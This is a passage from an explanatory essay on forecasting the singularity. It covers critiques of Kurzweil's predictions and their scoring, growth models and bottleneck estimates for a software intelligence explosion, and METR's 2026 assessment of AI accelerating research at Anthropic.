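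The programmer Dan Luu makes a more technical criticism in *Futurist predictions*, a review of well-known futurists' records. He argues that Kurzweil relied on the shape of the curve and missed what chip engineers could have told him. Around 2001, chip makers were racing to beat an industry schedule, which briefly made progress look faster than exponential. Luu recalls that semiconductor engineers knew the spurt couldn't last, and that even undergraduate courses covered the reasons.

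Luu's best example is Kurzweil's 2001 claim that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. At that rate, people would gain remaining years faster than they used them up. Life expectancy was actually rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and the rise was slowing in the places where people already lived longest. By 2016, Kurzweil had moved the date for gaining more than a year every year to 2029.

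Kurzweil has also changed where he says the trend applies. In 2001 he said that accelerating returns apply "to all of technology". In 2010, answering people who asked why razors hadn't reached eight blades, he said they apply only to information technologies. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it makes his broader vision of 2045 harder to support, because much of that vision depends on medicine and on tiny machines inside the body.

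Modis also objects to the choice of milestones. Besides the chart of computers, Kurzweil uses a much longer one that runs from the first cells to the World Wide Web, in which the gaps between great events shrink from billions of years to a few. It is easy to produce such a chart by accident, because people remember the recent past in more detail. They list the telephone, the computer and the web as separate events but cover ten thousand years of prehistory with "fire". Kurzweil replies that he used lists compiled by other people, and that the gaps shrink in all of them. This answers the charge that he picked events to fit, but the bias remains because everyone who wrote a list lives in the same century.

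Modis compiled one of those sets of milestones himself. About twenty years later, he reported that the exponential trend implied roughly five new milestones as important as the transistor or the discovery of DNA's structure, but he could find none. This is a better test of the trend than arguing about past milestones such as fire. A historian writing today might well count AI systems that can hold a conversation and write software as one of the five.

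### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized the part of the forecast that the chart leaves out. They accept that a singularity may happen one day, but write that Kurzweil's timetable would require "a massive acceleration" in scientists' understanding of every facet of the human brain.

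AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* breaks the argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. A detailed understanding of the brain is unlikely by 2045, because researchers have barely started and progress would have to speed up enormously.

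Allen and Greaves think progress in understanding the brain will slow down. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so each discovery makes the remaining job look bigger. They call this the "complexity brake". Computing power per dollar can double every year while understanding of the brain improves slowly, in which case Kurzweil's exponential is the wrong measure of progress toward the singularity.

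Kurzweil answered within days. *Kurzweil responds* (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book whose title he was mocking, and had cited only the essay from 2001. Kurzweil's main scientific reply was that the genome, which holds the instructions for building a human body, brain included, compresses to roughly 50 million bytes, so the brain's basic design can't be as complicated as its trillions of connections suggest. Much of the wiring, he argued, must come from repeating simple patterns and then learning from experience.

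This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every connection is designed separately, but a weaker one to Allen and Greaves, because a short recipe can be very hard to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet people have studied the game for centuries without exhausting it.

The dispute was about an approach that AI developers mostly didn't take. The leading systems of 2026 are neural networks that learned from enormous amounts of text, and their developers didn't need a detailed map of the brain. Allen and Greaves had allowed for building an equivalent of the brain from scratch but expected little from it. Kurzweil preferred brain scanning, but in 2001 he had also written about combining massive neural networks with programs that would read the world's literature, and he expected computers to read and understand documents by the 2010s. That was a decent guess about the method, though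 his date was a few years early. The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but it is now a poor reason to doubt the 2029 date.

### Scoring the predictions for 2009 and 2019

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* made long lists of predictions for 2009, 2019 and 2029. Few futurists have given critics so many predictions to check. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he rated his own 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong.

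Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford University, was dissatisfied with the ratings he could find, so he organised a new one, *Assessing Kurzweil*, which he published in 2013. He split the book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. According to the companion post on method, 18 people volunteered and 9 of them rated statements, including one who rated all 172. Each received the statements in a different random order, so that nobody could rate only the ones that interested them. Armstrong let a prediction count if it had come true by 2011.

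The nine volunteers produced 531 ratings. A separate group on the volunteering site Youtopia rated the list without the random ordering and was harsher. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, using 105 statements and 34 assessors, most of whom rated every statement. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results.

| Who scored | Predictions | True or nearly true | False or nearly false |
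|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2%, with another 12% partly correct |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 67% |

(The volunteers' figures are shares of ratings, and the missing part of each row is mostly "cannot decide".)

Luu scored a different set of Kurzweil's predictions and got an accuracy of 7%. The set was a Wikipedia list that an admirer had cited as proof of the 86% figure.

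Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 went wrong mostly on virtual reality. He expected phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people might not know whether their visitor was really in the room, and an equally convincing artificial sense of touch. Every assessor who rated these forecasts marked them false. The assessors gave much better ratings to his forecast, far from obvious in 1999, that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost every move they made.

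### Why the scores differ so much

Part of the gap between 86% and 42% comes from how each side treats a near miss. Kurzweil rated 12 predictions "essentially correct" because he thought they would come true within a year or two. He defends this by pointing to a $20,000 bet he made in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that human judges would fail to tell it from a person in conversation. If a machine failed in 2029 and passed in 2033, Kapor would win the money, but Kurzweil thinks his view of the future would be the one that was nearly right, because his critics expect such things to take centuries.

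He has a point about the critics. But an investor who built a factory in time for 2029 could be bankrupt by 2033, and a margin of error is much more useful when the forecaster states it beforehand. The near misses are also only 8% of the total, so they can't explain most of the gap.

Kurzweil also interpreted his predictions generously when he graded them. He marked as correct his prediction that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry", citing evidence that included iPods pinned to blouses and a line of jackets with up to 24 pockets for gadgets. For the prediction that people would typically have a dozen computers on and around their bodies, he counted each core inside a chip as a separate computer. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* makes the same criticism of his 2005 onstage forecast that computers would disappear by 2010. If carrying a smartphone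 counts, they had already disappeared when he made the forecast.

The outside scores have problems too. In the discussion under Armstrong's results, readers pointed out that the total depends on how you divide Kurzweil's sentences into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that "intelligent roads" would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong counted this as two predictions, and one assessor marked the first, bolder one false and the second true. Someone who counted them together would have recorded a single failure. Many predictions also depend on the same technology, so if virtual reality disappoints, a dozen forecasts can fail for one reason and look like separate mistakes. Some volunteers may also have marked a prediction false because they didn't know about a product that existed.

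Even so, two groups of outsiders using the same list gave scores within 12 points of each other and more than 40 points below Kurzweil's own. People who mark their own work tend to score well. *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, another professional futurist's review of his own forecasts from the 1990s, rated 66% correct and 22% essentially correct.

Armstrong thought 42% was good, since many of the predictions were specific and random guesses would rarely have been right. He concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment. That seems about right, but nobody can measure it properly. Kurzweil attached no probabilities to his predictions, so his calibration can't be checked, and nobody asked a group of ordinary engineers in 1999 to make the same predictions for comparison.

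Any correction to Kurzweil's dates depends on whether he is early by a fixed number of years or by a proportion. Some readers noticed that many of his predictions for 2009 looked true by 2019. If he is always ten years early, human-level AI, which he expected in 2029, would arrive in 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he thinks, the thirty years from 1999 become sixty, and the date is 2059. Neither correction clearly applies to AI, because the same readers noted that he did worst on hardware and biology and much better on software such as speech recognition and translation, which often arrived late but did arrive.

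### What other long-range forecasts suggest

Kurzweil is only one forecaster. In 2012 Armstrong and a colleague, Kaj Sotala, gathered past predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their well-known finding that experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's was wrong, and came from a mistake in building and reading a spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The correction removes a reason for thinking the experts knew nothing special, but it doesn't show that their predictions were accurate.

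Kurzweil does rather well in this comparison because he has kept his 2029 date. It was thirty years away when he published it and is now three years away, whereas many AI forecasters have moved their dates later, so that their predictions stay the same number of years away.

Muehlhauser's review found little to learn from old forecasts because most were vague and carried no probabilities. Some forecasts that political experts made in 1988 and 1997 are an exception. The experts gave probabilities for events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues scored them in 2023. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but did no better at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster over longer time spans for border changes than for nuclear weapons.

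So knowing a subject can help with forecasts even decades ahead. But Tetlock's team deliberately chose slow-moving questions to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Most countries don't acquire a nuclear weapon in any given decade, so someone who predicts no change will usually be right. A singularity, by contrast, would be an extremely rapid change.

Luu reached a compatible conclusion from a very different group of people. The futurists who did badly applied one big idea to everything and didn't study their misses, while the forecasters who did well, such as Bill Gates and other early leaders at Microsoft, knew one industry in great depth. Luu picked the good forecasters from memory, so the comparison is loose. The pattern still fits Kurzweil, who was strongest on the software he had spent his career building and weakest on medicine.

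### The singularity announced in 2026

In May 2026, Demis Hassabis placed humanity in the "foothills" of the singularity, and in July, Elon Musk and Sam Altman declared that it had arrived. Their declarations came nineteen years before Kurzweil's date and within Vinge's window. Whether this counts for Vinge and against Kurzweil depends on what they meant by the singularity, and Gary Marcus objected that none of the three had defined it.

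The Week explains Altman's singularity as the point where people can no longer keep up with how quickly AI improves itself. This is looser than the older forecasts, since Vinge's requires a mind greater than a human one and Kurzweil's requires a billionfold increase in human intelligence. That increase has plainly not happened, but an engineer who can't keep up with new AI models might say that Altman's singularity already has.

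Other people quoted in the same article disagree with the announcements for different reasons. The technology executive Robert Szczerba grants that AI is advancing unusually fast and that a "gentler singularity" may be under way, but sees no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control. Nick Bostrom sees the "first stirrings" of self-improvement but thinks a large piece is missing, because current systems don't keep learning as they work. He compares them to a brilliant recruit always on the first day of the job. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". The announcements are nearly impossible to score, because Szczerba and Bostrom could both be right about the facts while Altman is also right by his own definition of "singularity".

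Marcus, at least, made a prediction that can be checked. He doubts that later generations will call any single moment the singularity, and says that if there is one, it won't come this decade. If he means the same thing by the word as Vinge did, one of them will have been wrong by the end of 2030.

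## The growth model behind a software intelligence explosion

Kurzweil's dates depend on computing getting cheaper every year, but the most developed recent argument for an intelligence explosion assumes a roughly fixed stock of chips. It is about whether better algorithms, data and code could cause an explosion by themselves, which researchers call a software intelligence explosion. This version of the loop has the fastest feedback.

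Good and Chalmers left open whether the research workforce would grow fast enough to keep progress accelerating. Economists have an equation for this question.

### The equation

Charles Jones, an economist, published the equation in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is software quality. One way to measure it is by how little compute (computing power) a given result takes. If the methods of 2025 need a third of the compute that the methods of 2024 needed for the same performance, A has tripled.
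- dA/dt is how fast A is rising at a given moment.
- E is effective research labour, meaning the number of researchers, human or artificial, adjusted for how good they are.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only about 41% faster, because they duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same team can improve A by the same percentage every year for ever. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time A doubles.

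While humans do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose AI systems do all of it. As in Ord's labour explosion, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many artificial researchers. E is then proportional to A, and replacing E with A (times a constant) gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, c × A^(λ−β). If λ is bigger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down.

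Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, holds steady if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1.

The threshold is r = 1 because full automation doubles the number of researchers each time A doubles. Each doubling of A also makes the next improvements harder to find, so a company needs more researchers to keep up the same percentage growth. It needs 41% more at r = 2, twice as many at r = 1, and four times as many at r = 0.5. Full automation therefore supplies more researchers than needed when r is above 1 and too few when r is below 1.

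Making E proportional to A is easiest to justify when better software means AI researchers that take less compute to run. If it means smarter researchers instead, E depends on how many ordinary researchers each smarter one is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that E still rises in proportion to A in this case, but admit that this is questionable.

### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues give an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Because λ − β = 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

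The model's first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements currently take to double training efficiency. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. The model rounds this up to nine, which take about 17 months in total. By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The table compares that example with two others. In one, r is exactly 1. In the other, β stays at 1.01 but λ falls to 0.80, which makes r 0.79.

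| Months taken by | r = 1.39 | r = 1 | r = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd doubling | 3.4 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 3rd doubling | 2.6 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| 6th doubling | 1.1 | 4.5 | 9.3 |
| 9th doubling | 0.5 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| All nine | 17 | 40.5 | 78 |

When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but progress doesn't stop. Even with r at 0.79, nine doublings, which make software 512 times better, take only six and a half years.

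The example is conservative in starting from today's pace of progress, because the jump from thousands of human researchers to the equivalent of millions should speed up progress before the feedback loop completes its first cycle.

The equation is too aggressive in another way. If every doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, infinitely many of them fit into about 19 months, so software quality would reach infinity two months after the tenfold mark. Nobody expects that to happen, so the equation must stop being accurate at some earlier point, but it can't be used to work out when.

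### Where the estimates of r come from

The values of λ and β in the example are averages from *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an article for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measured research input by counting published papers, and output by using existing estimates of how fast each field's software had improved.

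The central estimates of r range from about 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are very wide: 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. Language models rely on a design trick called residual connections, which came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind them. Ho and Whitfill therefore also tried a measure based on OpenAI's budget since late 2022. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency roughly tripled. Compute takes about two-thirds of the research money, so it gets two-thirds of the weight. Those figures put r at about 0.96, just on the other side of the line. (Counting academic research as well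 would probably raise it again, since academic inputs have grown more slowly.)

Other researchers also get values close to 1. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume that research inputs and software efficiency have both tripled each year, which makes r exactly 1. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) gets 1.07 by comparing how fast staff at AI companies has grown with how fast the compute needed for a fixed task has fallen. He compares this with older estimates, including one for computer vision from Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* and one for chess programs from the work behind Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*.

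| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Language models, cost of running them | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI companies' research | about 1 | not given |
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

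Chess has by far the best record of output, because chess programs have been rated for decades, and it is the only field in the table with a central estimate below 1. This slightly weakens the case for an explosion, though chess programs are very different from language models.

A more serious problem with all the estimates for modern AI is that they come from years when companies were also using far more compute, and some software improvements only help much on large computers. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when a company trains with a lot of compute and fairly small ones when it trains with little. Crediting the whole gain to research therefore overestimates r. In a software intelligence explosion the supply of chips stays roughly fixed, so the relevant r would be lower than the one in the historical data, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge.

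They also list reasons why r could be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training and better tools for using it. The equation may also understate how much cleverer researchers contribute, since perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could match one genius.

The 17-month estimate is less reliable than the claim that r is above 1. A λ of 1.40 implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones's model assumes that extra researchers get in each other's way, which would keep λ at 1 or below. Ho and Whitfill call values above 1 unrealistic but hope that r, the ratio of λ to β, is still roughly right. However, the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, so halving both would leave r at 1.39 but increase the time needed to reach the tenfold pace from 17 months to about 32.

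### Ideas getting harder to find

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb concluded in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find. In the equation, β represents this pattern, which they found in computer hardware, farming and drug development.

Researchers have already found some of the easy gains in AI, and each can be discovered only once. Tadepalli gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

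Bloom's finding shows that β is well above zero. The model already accounts for this in r, so the finding doesn't refute the possibility of an explosion, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. The dispute is about whether λ is bigger than β.

Bloom's figures are hard to apply to a software explosion because his team measured research input in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. A software explosion increases only the labour. Chan and colleagues note that the relevant r is therefore lower than it would be if every input grew together.

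### Compute for experiments

An AI researcher needs chips to test an idea for a better training method. If the number of researchers grows without more chips, each researcher gets a smaller share. Whether this stops the loop depends on how far researchers can make up for scarce chips, such as by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. When it is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, the scarce input eventually limits output. At 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

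*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between chips and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, using 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024. The estimate is based on how each company's mix of the two changed as prices changed. Computing got much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies used far more of it per employee. On that evidence the elasticity is 2.58, so researchers can replace chips quite easily, and the condition for an explosion is still that r is above 1.

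But experiments may have to grow along with the models, because a test on a tiny model may reveal little about a huge one. Whitfill and Wu therefore reran the analysis, counting how many experiments near the size of the largest models each company could afford. The elasticity was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for inputs that are useless without each other, like left and right shoes. If the elasticity is 0, an explosion would require a negative β, meaning that ideas got easier to find as software improved. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

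So the same 27 observations support opposite answers, and the choice between them depends on whether experiments have to scale up.

The −0.10 estimate is less reliable than it might seem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training its models. This makes the number of large experiments the same for every company in every year, so the analysis can't easily detect a company replacing experiments with staff. They warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. The one-third figure is also doubtful, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

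At an intermediate elasticity of exactly 1, a shortage of chips slows progress but never caps it. Ho and Whitfill calculate that in this case, if two-thirds of research spending goes to compute, every estimate of r should be cut to a third, which puts all of them below 1. Even the estimate of 1.89 for language models falls to 0.63. If λ in the 17-month example is cut to a third, the nine doublings take more than 23 years.

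Suppose the elasticity is about 0.83, slightly below 1. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a formula common in economics then implies that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times faster.

A thirtyfold speed-up is still large, since it would squeeze two and a half years of progress into a month. It is also compatible with the 23 years, which concerns whether the loop can keep speeding itself up from today's pace. The factor of 30 is the jump a company could get by suddenly adding a huge number of researchers, and a company could get a large jump even if the loop faded afterwards.

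There may be ways round the shortage. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and automated researchers might get better at it. If experiments could stay the same size, more efficient software would let a company run more of them on the same chips. But if experiments have to grow with the largest models, efficiency doesn't help, because it reduces the compute needed for the experiments and the models by the same proportion.

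### Data

The equation has no term for data, although AI systems learn from it. Chan and colleagues report that text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Companies increasingly use their models to generate training data instead. For example, a model attempts many mathematics problems, a checker discards the wrong answers, and the next model learns from the rest. This works well where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics, code and much of AI research.

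People disagree about how much progress the available data will allow. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that automated researchers would soon find ways to learn from much less data. He knows this is possible because people do it: a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, a tiny fraction of the driving time a self-driving car needs.

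Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, replies that much of the necessary data doesn't exist yet. Running a computer cluster the size of a small city, or judging which research idea is worth a month's work, takes know-how that people have never written down. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chip maker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their job, collecting enough data would take months and the first attempt wouldn't work. He expects delays of this kind to stretch an explosion over several more years.

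Davidson's example shows that efficient learning is possible, but not that anyone will discover how to do it within months. Reed's example is stronger for chip making than for software research, where the experts already work at the AI companies and computers record most of what they do. But Peter McIntyre, who runs a company that builds practice environments for AI systems, reports a shortage of experts even in software research. His company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and few are available to hire.

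Some researchers think most past software progress came from better data. If so, estimates of r partly reflect how fast people can produce good data. Ho and Whitfill say that learning that this is true could lower their confidence in an explosion, though they add that AI systems might also produce good data.

### Tasks that resist automation

The basic equation treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible, and splits progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much research it gets done per unit of compute on those tasks.

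A software intelligence explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research. Suppose AI does 90% of the work instantly and for free, and people do the remaining 10%. If every task is essential and none can substitute for another, research output rises at most tenfold. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, which adds no new researchers.

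A few tasks that are hard to automate might limit research output a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how far plentiful work on other tasks can make up for too little on these. With Tadepalli's baseline value for this substitution, the same 10% of human work would allow research output to rise more than 360-fold.

He estimates the returns for each part separately, and each has to exceed 1, just as r does. His estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. The capability figure comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of task AI systems can complete half of the time. By his calculation, each doubling of that length lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people.

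When he ran the model 200,000 times with different plausible inputs, an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the input ranges he chose. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the runs. In this model, slow gains in efficiency are more likely to prevent an explosion than the stubborn tasks that worry many people.

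That conclusion assumes that longer tasks are harder to automate. But some quick tasks, such as deciding which of two research directions looks more promising, may remain hard to automate for years. His model also leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it can't show whether a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion.

AI progress can accelerate while people still do part of the research, and Cunningham and colleagues work out a condition for this. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into a single score. Doubling software efficiency raises the score by a known amount, and a higher score makes researchers more productive. For this loop to sustain itself, each extra point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has recently raised it by 9%.

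They also expect progress to come in spurts. Suppose training a model takes two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step becomes free, the total cost falls only by half. The gains look explosive for a while and then stop until AI learns to improve the other step. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double its speed on that chip.

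### Long training runs and the time between generations

In the 17-month example, the last four doublings take about three months in total. That sixteenfold improvement would have to happen in the time it now takes to train one leading model.

That is possible. A company could keep improving an existing model without retraining it from scratch, use its efficiency gains to train faster, or make bigger improvements less often. But the equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each new idea made every researcher slightly better the moment someone had it. Toby Ord asked what happens when improvements arrive in steps instead.

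Ord starts from the same kind of equation, which he writes as dA/dt = k × A^r. His exponent r equals 1 + λ − β, not the ratio λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because both have their threshold at 1. In the 17-month example both are about 1.39, but only because β happens to be almost exactly 1. If λ and β are both halved, the ratio stays at 1.39 and Ord's r drops to about 1.2.

In this equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite time. On a chart, the curve approaches a vertical line (a vertical asymptote). Ord calls such growth singular, and shows that the link between faster-than-exponential growth and singular growth comes from the choice of equation.

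If dA/dt = A × log(A) instead, growth is still faster than exponential, because the growth rate rises with A. But log(A) rises so slowly that A never reaches infinity. This could happen if there were A researchers and each became a little more productive as the others made discoveries, in proportion to log(A). Kurzweil preferred this form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Hans Moravec. It gives the double exponential growth he thought he saw in the history of computing. He doubted the version in which A reaches infinity because he couldn't see how to get infinite knowledge "from a finite world".

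Ord then divides time into trips round the loop. The generation time is how long one trip takes, and A rises by some amount at the end of each trip. He proves that A reaches infinity at a finite time if, and only if, two things are true:

1. The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in A, added together, grow without limit.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in 1985 that meets both. AI systems do the research that doubles the speed of computers, and since they run on those computers, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on, as in Chalmers's extreme case, and add up to four years.

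A can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. If they were 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum would grow without limit, and A would never get there, however large the gains. If they shrink as Solomonoff's do, A can reach infinity in a finite time even if it grows by only one unit per generation. The outcome therefore depends far more on how soon each improvement follows the last than on how large it is.

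In practice some step will always take time. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades, and designing a better training method takes months. A company can rewrite the software that surrounds a model in seconds, but that alone would soon stop helping. So if AI systems set off explosive growth, Ord expects it by default to be faster than exponential but without a singularity.

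He sketches one way this could go. Progress starts at today's exponential rate and speeds up as machines take over and the generation time falls. When the generation time can't fall any further, progress settles into a new, much faster exponential rate. Eventually it levels off as AI approaches some limit.

Whether growth has a vertical asymptote matters more to mathematicians than to people living through an intelligence explosion, which doesn't need one. Ord himself notes that a steady tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year.

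### What the model can support as a forecast

According to the model, progress will speed up a great deal within a few years if AI systems can do all AI research, if r stays well above 1 with a fixed stock of chips, and if progress isn't limited by data, experiments or training time. The 17 months start on the day AI can do all the research, and the equation doesn't predict when that will be.

Of those conditions, the one about r has the most evidence, which mostly puts r near 1 but doesn't settle whether it is above or below. In that range, a small error in r changes the forecast a lot. The nine doublings take 17 months if r is 1.39 and six and a half years if it is 0.79. It is reasonable to call a software intelligence explosion plausible on this evidence, but not to call it probable by a particular year.

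Economists have also tested Jones's equation mainly on economies where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but in an explosion the research workforce might grow a thousandfold in a few years. The equation has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that a large enough workforce could complete any given amount of research in five minutes. In reality, experiments take time to run, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

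r also cannot stay above 1 forever, because software will eventually approach physical limits. Forethought assumes that, once AI can do the research, software could still become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace. Those figures are guesses, but even the lower one is far larger than a 512-fold improvement. If the 17-month forecast fails, physical limits probably won't be the reason.

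Better measurements would remove some of the uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill want AI companies to give randomly chosen teams different amounts of compute and see how much each team discovers, which would test the experiment bottleneck directly. Tadepalli finds that knowing how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an intelligence explosion, more than all his other inputs combined.

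Even perfect measurements over a few years wouldn't prove that an explosion was coming. Ord shows that whether A reaches infinity depends on the whole future path of growth, and a slow stretch now could be followed by a faster one later. A measured r of 1.3 would be evidence for an explosion and 0.7 would be evidence against one, but r could change as AI took over more of the work.

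## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research in 2026

By 2026, AI companies were using AI in enough of their research that outsiders could try to measure how much it helped. The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was the main reason.

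Whether a software explosion keeps accelerating depends on r, the returns to research effort. A doubled pace doesn't measure r, because a company could work at twice its old speed for years without speeding up again.

### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed about fifteen employees. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they also had test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, counts of lines of code, and the company's own surveys of how much AI was helping.

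Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. Midway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One METR team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

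METR wrote about 100 pages. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR could disclose any removals and whether its conclusions depended on the removed material. The conclusions did depend on that material, which included most of the evidence METR had found most informative, such as estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving and details of what might slow the research down.

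Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks". His reason is believable, since competitors would want to know how to speed up their research. But with those details removed, readers can check only part of METR's case and must trust METR about the rest. METR admits that this is far from ideal, and that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

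### The steeper line since October 2025

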